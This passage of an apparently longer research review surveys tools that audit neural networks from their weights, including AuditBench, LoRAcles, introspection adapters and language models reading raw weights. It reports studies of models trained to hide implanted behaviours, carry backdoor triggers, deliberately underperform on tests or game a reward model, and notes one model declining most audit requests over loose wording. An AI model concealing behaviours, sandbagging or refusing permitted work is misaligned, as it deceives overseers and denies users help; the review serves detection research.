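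### AuditBench

The main test for LoRAcles is a collection of fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours each. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They implanted each behaviour in two ways:

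- with 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behaviour
- with 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour

The models often confessed to their implanted behaviours when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them not to. One method trains the model to imitate answers with the confessions edited out. The other, KTO, also penalises the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gives 56 models. Other versions are built on the smaller Qwen3-14B.

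To compare auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent question each model and then make ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool they tested, which has another language model write varied pieces of text for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

The training method made a large difference. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and then imitated the edited answers, compared with 22.2% for those that learned from conversations and then went through KTO. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than behaviours that emerge in other ways.

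### What LoRAcles can find

De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that LoRAcles are the best tool so far on AuditBench. In April 2026, ceselder published scores for a LoRAcle based on Qwen3-14B in *blessed_run_2*. The LoRAcle answered four to eight times for each model.

| Test | Models | At least one answer right | Share of all answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | 56 | 78.6% | 56.0% |
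| Naming a backdoor's trigger | 20 | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| Other unfamiliar fine-tunes | 22 | 45.5% | 27.4% |

The last column is the better guide to practical use, since an auditor wouldn't know which answer was right. The gap between the two measures can be much larger. The LoRAcle for adapters of varying rank gave at least one right answer for 48.2% of the AuditBench models, but only 13.1% of its answers were right.

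The scores in the table are probably somewhat high, because ceselder used them to choose this version from a longer training run. By the end of the run, the score for triggers had fallen from 60.0% to 35%. Scores also depend on how the hidden behaviour is worded for the language model that grades the answers. In the varying-rank experiments, loose paraphrases inflated scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

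As with other tools, LoRAcles did better on models trained on documents. In ceselder's breakdown, the score was 71.4% for the easiest group of AuditBench models and 42.9% for the hardest. LoRAcles may have an advantage on the document-trained half because their own training adapters also learned from documents. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a much simpler method that keeps only the strongest component of each weight difference. It had a success rate of 85–98% on document-trained models but only 18–38% on those trained on conversations. The conversation-trained models are therefore the more informative test of a LoRAcle.

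Three other results go beyond AuditBench:

- **Backdoor triggers.** The detectors described earlier give a model a suspicion score, whereas a LoRAcle can sometimes name the trigger. The triggers in question are semantic, which means that they depend on what a prompt is about instead of on a fixed string. A request to correct spelling is one example. *LoRAcles* describes its method as the first with non-trivial performance on this task.
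- **Subliminal learning.** A model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs, such as lists of numbers, have no visible connection to the trait. Someone who inspected the training data would find nothing, so detecting the trait from the weights is useful. De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that LoRAcles can do this.
- **Full fine-tunes.** LoRAcles can describe some behaviours of models whose weights all changed. For these, the procedure first reduces each weight difference to its 16 strongest components. A rank-16 adapter has no others, but a full weight difference usually has many more.

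De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that the main limits of LoRAcles are that they often hallucinate and currently reveal only the most salient change. If someone fine-tuned a model for customer service and also planted a minor hidden behaviour, a LoRAcle would probably describe only the customer service. They therefore consider the method of limited use beyond narrow fine-tunes.

Another gap is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k*, ceselder reports that every LoRAcle tested from the same family of training recipes missed it in a finance-related model.

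### More adapters or better ones

Generating adapters from documents requires no human labels, so the training set can be very large. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that performance improved smoothly as the training set grew to 100,000 adapters, though they think the method may need changes to benefit from more.

A smaller experiment, *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, gives a less even picture. The scores are the share of all answers that were right.

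| Training adapters | AuditBench | Other unfamiliar fine-tunes | Naming a backdoor's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 4.8% | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| 5,000 | 8.3% | 12.7% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 8.9% | 15.6% | 6.2% |
| 25,000 | 9.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Training LoRAcles on ten times as many adapters roughly doubled their AuditBench score, but they got worse at naming triggers. The trigger test had only 20 backdoors, so the decline may be noise. The LoRAcles trained on more adapters also trained for more steps, so the gains can't be attributed to adapter variety alone.

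How the adapters are made can matter more than how many there are. ceselder first trained each persona adapter to imitate the tokens chosen by a model playing the persona. Increasing the number of adapters from 1,000 to 11,000 lowered the share of AuditBench models with at least one right answer from 59.4% to 52.3%. In a second version, each adapter learned to match the probabilities that the imitated model gave to its 20 most likely next tokens. The share then rose from 67.0% to 72.8% as the number of adapters grew. Matching probabilities gives the adapter much more information per token, and it may leave a clearer trace of the persona in the weights.

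### Fine-tuned models that describe themselves

Goel and colleagues' own solution, Diff Interpretation Tuning, doesn't use weights as an input. They add a second adapter A to a fine-tuned model and ask the combined model what it learned. They train A on many fine-tuned models M₁, …, Mₙ at once, with a question qᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ for each, by minimising

L(A) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | qᵢ; Mᵢ + A).

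Only A changes, so it has to work with every fine-tuned model. In each layer, the original weights W₀, the fine-tuning update ΔWᵢ and A all act on the same input x, and the layer adds up the results:

W₀x + ΔWᵢx + Ax.

When a fine-tuned model describes itself, the update affects the answer only by changing how the model processes the question. A LoRAcle instead receives directions from the update that don't depend on any question. Self-description also requires running the suspicious model, which an auditor may want to avoid.

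In their first experiment, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 adapters. Each made a model bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained A on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100, using a question that never contained the code. A language model graded the named topics from 1 to 5. The average was 4.76 with A, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned model directly and 1.38 for guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions. When the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, the score was at least 4.58. A also worked well on adapters of higher rank. On full fine-tunes, it worked well for one language model and less well for another.

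In the second experiment, each of 8,860 adapters was trained on 100 invented news stories based on one headline, which the stories never stated. A second version of A, trained to write the headline, did better than a language model that summarised a story written by the fine-tuned model. This version and the one trained on hidden topics were each essentially useless at the other's task.

### Introspection adapters

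In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this narrowness with a larger language model and more varied training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 682 models in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful roles, harmless roles and odd habits that rarely appear. Most of the main results come from an introspection adapter trained on six of the categories.

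They first trained the adapter with the same objective as Goel and colleagues, then added a stage of direct preference optimisation. They collected the adapter's reports on models it had not yet trained on, used a language model to score the reports for accuracy, and trained the adapter further to favour accurate reports over inaccurate ones. This improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model.

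With the introspection adapter as a tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the real lead may be as small as one percentage point. On its own, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. Shenoy and colleagues also tested it on three other kinds of model:

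| Test models | Result |
|---|---|
| Nine that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher | The adapter's reports revealed the compliance at least once for seven of the nine, but never mentioned the cipher |
| One that learned 52 habits for pleasing a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) | It admitted to 16, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never stated the underlying goal |
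| Two that deliberately underperform on tests | 33.0% of reports mentioned underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which do not underperform |

The 15.8% shows how common false reports are. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to models without an implanted behaviour, it often described behaviours from its training set. Including harmless roles in the mix of categories lowered the rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%.

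Larger language models did much better. On new models from familiar categories, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10%. Training on more categories helped mainly with familiar kinds of model. At 14 billion parameters, the share rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

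That 10.0% is far below the 56.0% scored by ceselder's LoRAcle, which uses the same base model. The comparison is unequal because the LoRAcle was trained on many more fine-tuned models and with reinforcement learning, while these introspection adapters were trained without the preference stage. Still, it suggests that reading weights can compete with self-description when training data is plentiful.

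Shenoy and colleagues argue that their adapter mostly brings out knowledge the fine-tuned model already has. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a full rank-16 adapter, and such a small adapter has little room to store a method for interpreting weights. A LoRAcle must learn to interpret an unfamiliar kind of input, which may be why it needs many more examples.

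### Averaging fine-tuned models

Both kinds of training need many fine-tuned models. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that a self-description adapter soon memorises the models it is trained on. Its training loss fell below 0.01 within 300 steps, and its AuditBench score peaked early and then declined slightly.

Their remedy is to create new training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models:

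θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

with a random λ between 0 and 1. A language model combines the two descriptions into one correct answer. This is the MixUp method that Shamsian and colleagues used on INRs. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point blend much better than separately trained INRs, and the average usually retains something of both behaviours.

The share of correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points over six training runs when averages made up 75% of the training examples. Boëlle and colleagues also used models fine-tuned on 987 language tasks, such as translating Gujarati into Marathi. When they trained the adapter on rank-1 models and tested it on rank-64 ones, averaging raised the grade from 3.89 to 4.19 out of 5. Averaging also helped when the test models had been trained with other learning rates or for longer.

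Each of these language tasks also appeared in the training set with different data, so the experiment shows that averaging helps an adapter recognise tasks from its training set in the weights of new models. The AuditBench result is better evidence that averaging helps with new behaviours.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

In all of these experiments, the correct answer was something researchers had deliberately taught the model. Fine-tuning can also have side effects. For example, a model trained on ordinary customer-service conversations may become more willing to help with harmful requests, even though nothing in its training data is about harm. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained models to report such side effects.

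Researchers collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face and gave each one 1,523 prompts from safety tests, in 13 categories such as violence and cybercrime. A language model scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. The correct answer for a category is the change in average score from the original model to the fine-tuned one. If the original model averages 1.4 on cybercrime and the fine-tuned one averages 2.1, the fine-tuned model is riskier by 0.7.

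Yoshida and colleagues also redesigned the introspection adapter. The usual adapter receives only a layer's input, x, while theirs receives W₀x and ΔWx separately, so it can distinguish the fine-tuning's contribution from that of the original weights. This is somewhat like a probing method in which the probes are the values of x produced as the model processes the question. The new design generally did better than the usual one, and both worked to some extent on models and safety categories that were absent from training.

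An adapter could do well on new categories by judging whether a model has become riskier overall, because a model that becomes more willing to help with violence probably also becomes more willing to help with cybercrime. Success on new models is stronger evidence, because it requires the adapter to detect what a particular fine-tuning did.

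## General-purpose language models given raw weights

The meta-models described so far were trained to read weights using collections of example networks. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, has had no such training, as far as anyone outside the company knows. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that Astra can nevertheless name the game a small network plays by looking at its raw weights. They call this reading weights "natively" and suggest that it could matter a great deal for interpretability.

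### Raw numbers, code and forward passes

The networks play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway (a game about a chicken crossing a road) on a 10 × 10 grid. The input has five channels: four record the positions of the agent, moving objects, reward targets and obstacles, and the fifth describes the previous frame. These 500 inputs feed two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, followed by one output for each of five actions. Each network has 17,253 weights and biases, including 16,000 in the first weight matrix.

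The prompt listed these numbers as text, with the input channels labelled. The model had to identify the game the network had learned, without using code or a calculator. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) checked that the four prompts differed only in the weights. Astra named all four games, with 99% confidence for Breakout.

Other experiments gave Astra more than raw numbers. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, went through all eight experiments in the post and sorted strong evidence from weak. Four of them tested reading:

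| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | Raw weights | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a small image generator draws | Raw weights | 3 of 3 |
| Name the language a tiny text model learned, without its first and last layers | Weights and Python | 6 of 6 attempts on three models |
| Pick the sycophantic one of two language models | Weights and Python | 0 of 4 |
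| The same, with an easier rule | Also attention patterns on texts of Astra's choice | 3 of 3 |

The shapes are easier to identify than they sound, because the last layer of each image generator connects hidden neurons to pixels, so its weights already look somewhat like the picture. In the third experiment, Astra was only 48–62% confident in its choice among three languages, but it also identified the attention heads that copy earlier text. That result is more convincing because its list matched measurements exactly in all three models. Success in the last row required running the models, and guessing would get all three answers right one time in eight.

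Astra also wrote game-playing networks from scratch and repaired a failing driving policy, both in single replies without tools. It had Python and 50 forward passes for the post's most famous result, in which it raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the model's weights. The edit worked by stopping the model from repeating itself.

### Repeating the game experiment

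Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute began a replication the day after the post appeared (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). They gave each of the four game networks to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 three times, and each model named the correct game in all 12 trials. When they shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the correct answers had not been guesses based on the description of the grid.

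The shuffled control matters more for weaker models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right game or shape in 11 of 28 cases with real weights and in 4 of 14 with shuffled ones, so it was probably guessing most of the time. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was right in 50 of 132 runs with real weights and 17 of 116 with shuffled ones, so it evidently gets some information from the weights. Willison got three right answers from this model in three finished attempts, which made it look more reliable than it is.

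### A map anyone can draw

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that three lines of code reveal most of what is needed to name the games. Each input, such as "the agent is in row 10, column 4", has 32 outgoing weights, one to each neuron in the first hidden layer. Their combined size is

h = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²).

Colouring each cell of the grid by its value of h gives one heatmap per channel. The order of the hidden neurons does not affect h, so permutation symmetry is not a problem.

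The maps show the layout of a game because a weight's gradient is its input multiplied by an error signal from the neuron it feeds. If an object never appears in a cell, that input is always zero, so its gradient is always zero and its weights keep their small starting values. The agent in Breakout is a paddle that moves only along the bottom row, so only that row stands out in the agent's map. In Pong the agent's map shows a column, and in Pac-Man it shows the corridors of the maze.

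Astra had to work this out without running any code. *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) offers a clue to how it might do so. Eam and Skye gave Astra the colour values of an image as a plain list of numbers, without giving the image's dimensions or saying that it showed a playing card. Astra's best guess, the jack of spades, was correct, and it guessed correctly again when they changed the width from 100 pixels to 94. Astra can apparently arrange a long list of numbers into a picture, and the first layer of a game network is close to being a picture.

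### New games

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra reads more than the layout. They trained networks on three games of their own, with the same grid and channels, and asked Astra about each network three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that fires at it | The goal is on the bottom row, hazards move, and "up" has no effect | The ship fires the hazards |
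| Whac-A-Mole, in which the "do nothing" action hits a mole | Nine holes in a 3 × 3 pattern, some of them dangerous | How to hit a mole; the answers said that stepping on one collects it |
| A shooter stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots | The layout and, in one run of three, the shooting | Missed shots wrap around the screen and can hit the shooter |

Astra named Whac-A-Mole in all three runs. An earlier network with less training used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six, so it was clearly using the weights. But it called the earlier network's game a treasure hunt. It called the asteroid game Frogger every time, although its description of the layout was almost exact.

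The later layers determine what an action does, but they hold only about 1,250 of the numbers and have no labelled grid. Astra's one success with the shooter used these layers. It saw that "up" and "down" had strong, specialised weights even though the agent never left its row, and inferred with 64% confidence that these actions did something other than move it. The heatmaps don't show any of these rules, so a person looking at them would miss much the same things as Astra.

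### Looking for poisoned language models

Takehi and colleagues suggested that language models might one day audit other models without running them, but they did not test this on backdoors. Goworek and colleagues ran such a test by giving Astra the weights of two language models as text files, telling it that one was poisoned, and asking which. Astra could open files but could not run code.

Both models were versions of Olmo 3 with 190 million parameters. The poisoned one had a backdoor that made it write gibberish after a certain keyword. The backdoor came either from poisoned examples mixed in throughout training or from a little extra training on them at the end. In two further tests, Astra had to pick the bad one of two adapters for another language model. The bad adapter either gave the model a malicious persona (a liar or a scammer) or contained a backdoor.

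| Which one is bad? | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 | No better than chance |

The Qwen figures in the first two rows exclude runs that reached the turn limit. Random guessing would be right half the time and would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time, so the second row is weak evidence. Guessing would get at least 23 of 32 right only about 1% of the time, but those 32 trials used just four adapters, two malicious and two harmless. If one adapter looked odd for an unrelated reason, many of the trials would repeat the same lucky guess.

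Astra got a perfect score because, in all ten runs, it found a few special tokens whose input weights were trained in the poisoned model but untouched in the clean one. These tokens hardly ever occur in normal text. Astra identified them as the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. A backdoor that produces ordinary sentences would presumably not leave this clue. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly answered, incorrectly, that someone had trained it to stop writing early.

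Astra did not find a trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of these tests, whereas LoRAcles, which train on thousands of adapters, can sometimes name a trigger. Astra was also told that exactly one of the two candidates was bad. An auditor usually has a single model and no such guarantee, and the experiment doesn't show how often Astra would flag a clean model.

### Image classifiers and familiar datasets

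The labelled channels in the game experiment help a language model a lot. Ahmed removed most of that help by testing Claude Opus 5.5 on small image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. The prompt gave the layer formulas and every weight to three decimal places, labelled the input channels only as red, green and blue, and left out the class names. Claude had no tools.

| What the classifier learned | Claude's answer | Confidence |
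|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90% and 92% |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs reordered | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, with the weights then shuffled | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | MNIST | 80% and 85% |
| Cats and dogs | CIFAKE (another public image set) and Cats vs Dogs | 30% and 35% |
| Fast food | CIFAR-10 | 45%, 50% and 60% |
| SAT-6 (satellite pictures) | Animal photographs from CIFAR-10 | 70% |

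The second row shows that Claude relied on CIFAR-10's standard class order to name the outputs. That order puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six. The split is visible in the last layer, where several hidden neurons raise the scores of one group and lower those of the other. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the classifier just as accurate. Claude found the group at its new positions, so it had read the weights. But it named the outputs as if they were still in the standard order, calling automobile and truck "deer" and "horse", and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. It would not have needed the order if it had traced a truck's visual features through to an output.

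Claude's arithmetic was often good. For the KMNIST networks, it worked out that the pictures might be grey even though the prompt described them as colour. When a grey picture is copied into three channels, the weights for red, green and blue receive identical updates, so they can differ by no more than they did at the start. The usual software picks starting weights between −0.192 and 0.192, which limits the difference to 0.385. The largest differences in the two networks were 0.367 and 0.345. This doesn't prove the pictures were grey, because two of the fast-food networks, which learned from colour pictures, also stayed below the limit.

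Claude also worked out from a normalisation layer's running averages that one network had stopped after about three training steps. These averages start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each step, so three steps leave about 0.729 (0.9³) where the new values are close to zero.

Ahmed concludes that Claude combines local arithmetic with knowledge of famous datasets. In the satellite network, for example, Claude correctly found a feature that responds to green and favours output 4. That output stands for trees, but Claude called it "frog", a CIFAR-10 class. The network's shape can't be the only source of such answers, since Claude answered "CIFAR-10" for one classifier and "MNIST" for another of the same shape.

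Most of these results come from single runs with one language model. Ahmed did not ask Claude to compute the output for a given picture, which would have directly tested whether it can follow a signal through the layers. Claude said it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle, and following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be too much for any reader.

### When the language model can run code

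*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) has 42 tasks in which language models work with weights. Ten of the tasks test reading, and they include naming the environment in which a small network learned to act, finding the attention heads that copy earlier text, and working out from a weight difference which concept fine-tuning taught. The language model may analyse the weights with code but may not run the target network. The benchmark also reorders or rotates the target's hidden dimensions without changing its function, so remembering where something is in a public model doesn't help.

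GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 on reading, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744, two smaller Claude models scored 0.671 and 0.656, and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0.470. The researchers did not test Astra. These scores are lower bounds because any run that set off an automatic alarm for cheating scored 0, and nobody had yet reviewed those runs. Each score averages very different tasks, so a high score does not mean that a model is good at the hardest ones.

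Code also let Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 recover a complete program. Goworek and colleagues gave them a Breakout network that Astra had written and told them to analyse it without running it. Each produced a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The meta-models that decompile Tracr's output do much worse, but this network is even less like a trained network than Tracr's are. Astra had set only 4% of its weights, with a median size of 10, whereas training sets nearly all of them, with a median size of 0.08. Goworek and colleagues did not report a similar test on a trained network.

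A language model that can run code may not need a network's weights to work out what the network has learned. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested this with networks that predict whether a patient with bleeding around the brain will die within a month. The patients were simulated, with known relationships planted in the data. In one, a laboratory value had no effect up to 6, and each unit above 6 added 0.9 to the log-odds of death, so a value of 8 added 1.8. In another, risk rose only when two values were both high. Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. A relationship counted as found if the formula captured at least half of its strength.

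| Weights in the network | Weights in the prompt, no tools | Code and weights | Code and predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Reading without tools became unreliable once networks had a few thousand weights. In its unsuccessful replies, Astra wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned, so it described the network's behaviour near one typical patient instead. With code, Astra succeeded in every run, including six on a deeper network that the table omits. It did just as well when the code could only obtain the network's predictions. It also reported no false relationships in 21 runs on networks that had no planted relationship.

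On very small networks, Astra read the function and not just the pattern of numbers. Liu and Yang took two networks with 105 weights, reordered their hidden neurons and reversed the signs of half of them without changing the function. The strengths that Astra reported changed only from 2.35 to 2.44 in one network and from 1.72 to 1.71 in the other. Its reading was nearly invariant to both symmetries, although nobody had built that invariance into it.

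Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. Using code, Astra identified this group in all six runs. A simple search program found nearly the same group in under a second, but the researchers designed it knowing what kind of group to look for.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected whether Astra attempted the task. With a one-line instruction, it declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, often because the question did not fully define what counts as a distortion. With an added paragraph telling it to choose a sensible definition and continue, it declined none of 24 requests. A language model's low score may therefore reflect its instructions as much as its ability to read weights.

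Results were equal with and without the weights, but this may not hold for networks with backdoors. The networks in the study have at most 20 inputs and their outputs change smoothly, so a few well-chosen queries reveal most of their behaviour. Such queries would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, which the study did not include.

### Which claims survive

Takehi and colleagues claim that Astra reads weights far better than they would expect of people or conventional algorithms. Matthew Honnibal, a software developer whose criticism is cited by Willison and by Goworek and colleagues, objects that the post uses "natively" to mean both reading raw numbers and analysing a model with code. Liu and Yang's results support the objection, because the two methods differed greatly in reliability and only reading raw numbers depended on seeing the weights.

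Goedecke argues that a competent researcher could do everything in the post. This is clearly right for the heatmaps, and Maier points out that Astra found the copying heads with a method that human researchers had already published. Goedecke grants that people can't do such sums without a calculator, but calls this superhuman mental arithmetic, not superhuman research. The comparison with conventional algorithms fails for a similar reason, because a short script matches Astra on several of these tasks once someone knows what to look for, though Astra has the advantage of being able to choose the analysis itself.

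A language model with no known training for the task can extract real information from thousands of raw numbers, as the shuffled controls, the six holes and the reordered neurons all show. It can also tell what a network learned to do for familiar games on a labelled grid and for simple functions with a few hundred weights, but it fails for most of the rules in the new games and for the satellite pictures. Auditing language models this way is still mostly a hope, because Astra reliably recognised one crudely poisoned model but could not say what was wrong with it.

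Nobody outside the AI companies knows where the ability comes from. It appeared without any change in how the models split text into tokens, so Goworek and colleagues suspect it arose from further training of existing models, perhaps on programming. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks Astra probably learned it from earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. If so, the ability may work best on the kinds of network that people have already analyzed and written about.

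## How well the methods carry over to new sizes, designs and tasks

People will usually want to apply a meta-model to networks that differ from the ones it was trained on. The table shows one main experiment from each of the ten cases. The measures differ between rows, so scores in different rows are hard to compare.

| Method | Weights in each target | Training networks | Property | Best baseline | Similar networks | Distribution shift |
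|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics, Unterthiner and colleagues | 4,970 | 15,000 per image set | Accuracy | Flat list of weights, R² 0.97–0.99 | R² 0.98–0.99; tau 0.85–0.93 | Tau 0.60–0.80 on other images; 0.28–0.59 on ResNets |
| DWSNets | 1,185 | 55,000 | Digit stored in an INR | Flat list with matched neurons, 59.0% | 85.7% | |
| Graphs, Lim and colleagues | 970–87,658 | 15,000 | Accuracy | Flat list, tau 0.883 | Tau 0.908 | Tau 0.780 on wider networks, after training on the narrowest |
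| Autoencoder, Schürholt and colleagues | 4,970 | Fewer than 30,000 per image set | Accuracy; generalisation gap | Layer statistics, R² 0.79–0.83 for accuracy | R² 0.91–0.96 for accuracy; tau 0.35–0.56 for the gap | Tau −0.04 to 0.39 for the gap, on other images |
| ProbeX | One matrix of a ResNet-101 | Fewer than 1,000 | Classes in the training data | Linear classifier, 71.3% | 84.2% | |
| PEFTGuard | Adapters for models such as Llama-2-7B | Fewer than 13,300 | Backdoor | MNTD, AUROC 0.51 in one test | AUROC 0.98–1.00 | AUROC 0.66–0.99 on new attacks; 0.00 on AdaLoRA |
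| Weight oracle, Kabra and colleagues | About 2,000 | About 4,400 | Backdoor, after training on harmless faults | Hand-made statistic, AUROC 0.445–0.927 | | AUROC 0.744–0.889 |
| *W2T* | Adapters for a model with 3 billion | At most 9,000 | Accuracy on science questions | GL-net, rank correlation 0.942 | Rank correlation 0.954 | NDCG@10 of 0.657 for finding adapters trained on other tasks |
| LoRAcles | Adapters for models with 14 to 70 billion | Up to 100,000 | Description of the fine-tuning | Random weight tokens, typical probability 8% | Typical probability 17% | 56.0% of answers right on AuditBench |
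| GPT-6 Astra | 17,253 | None known | Game a network plays | Shuffled weights, about chance | 12 of 12 | Recovered the layout of three new games but missed most of the rules |

Every method scored on the same measure for both networks similar to its training networks and networks that differ from them does worse on the ones that differ. The size of the drop is hard to predict from the score on similar networks. PEFTGuard, for example, was almost perfect on familiar attacks but ranked every AdaLoRA adapter the wrong way round.

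The last column mixes several kinds of shift, which test a meta-model in different ways. A test network may come from a new training run, be trained on new data or have a new architecture. It may also be larger than the networks the meta-model was trained on, or have a property that none of them had.

### New training runs

Every design described so far can handle networks from new training runs of the same kind as those it learned from, and most published scores measure only this ability. The task can still be difficult when there are few networks to train on. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* compares several kinds of meta-model on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with varying settings. The first two columns of scores give Kendall's tau for predicted accuracy. The others give the AUROC for detecting three backdoor attacks that also appeared in the detector's training set.

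| Meta-model | Accuracy, 10% of the training networks | Accuracy, all training networks | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer statistics | 0.677 | 0.837 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| SANE | 0.584 | 0.633 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Plain graph | 0.744 | 0.900 | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Hierarchical graph, two levels | 0.846 | 0.902 | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 |

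The plain graph predicted accuracy as well as the hierarchical one, but it needed more networks to do so. It performed close to chance on two of the backdoor attacks, even though nothing about the attack had changed. The researchers trained only 200 backdoored networks per attack and suggest that simple statistics did well because they overfit less on small collections. A hierarchical version with attention between layers scored at least 0.999 on all three attacks. SANE's low scores may partly reflect its training set, which was about a fifth the size of the one in its original study.

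Atkinson also found that training on more networks can greatly reduce a meta-model's error. In his experiment with recurrent networks, the error was 0.72 after 60,000 networks, 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000.

### New training data

A meta-model that can read a network can also read others with the same architecture that were trained on different data, but its predictions for them may be wrong. In the Small CNN Zoo, rankings of networks by accuracy carried over reasonably well to other image sets, but the predicted accuracies did not. Training meta-models on varied collections of networks might help, although Falk and colleagues tested this only for generating weights.

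Atkinson's 2024 experiments went beyond the usual split between training and test networks by changing the target networks' task. He built his 60,000 classifiers from SqueezeNet 1.1, a pretrained image classifier with 1.2 million weights. For each one, he replaced the last 400,000 weights with random values, then trained the network to distinguish one ImageNet class from the other 999. Because all the networks started with the same pretrained features, he hoped their new weights would differ mainly in ways related to the class.

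The meta-model was a transformer with 400 million parameters. It received each of the seven replaced weight matrices as one token and ranked the 1,000 possible classes. When its training set included reordered copies, its top-ranked class was correct 71.3% of the time on new training runs.

Atkinson then trained a few classifiers to recognise two classes instead of one. A meta-model that had learned what the weights for each class look like should rank both classes near the top.

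| Result | 2 guesses | 10 guesses | 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-model found at least one class | 28.8% | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| Random guessing would find at least one | 0.4% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Meta-model found both classes | 1.4% | 8.1% | 45.7% |
| Random guessing would find both | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

These results are far better than chance, so some of what the meta-model learned carried over. But the loss is large for such a mild change, since the architecture, the pretrained features and the set of possible classes were all the same. The figures for ten guesses imply that a given one of the two classes appeared in the top ten about 32% of the time, compared with 86.2% for classifiers of a single class.

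Atkinson also scrambled the target networks' neurons, which showed that the meta-model relied partly on layer statistics. This reliance might explain part of the performance drop on two-class networks, if learning a second class changes those statistics.

### New architectures

An ordinary network that reads weights as a flat list needs target networks with the same layout as those it was trained on, and so does a DWSNet. Graph meta-models and autoencoders that read weights as tokens can read other layouts. So can methods that pass probes through the whole target, as long as the inputs and outputs mean the same thing from one target to the next. Meta-models for adapters usually work only with adapters for one base model.

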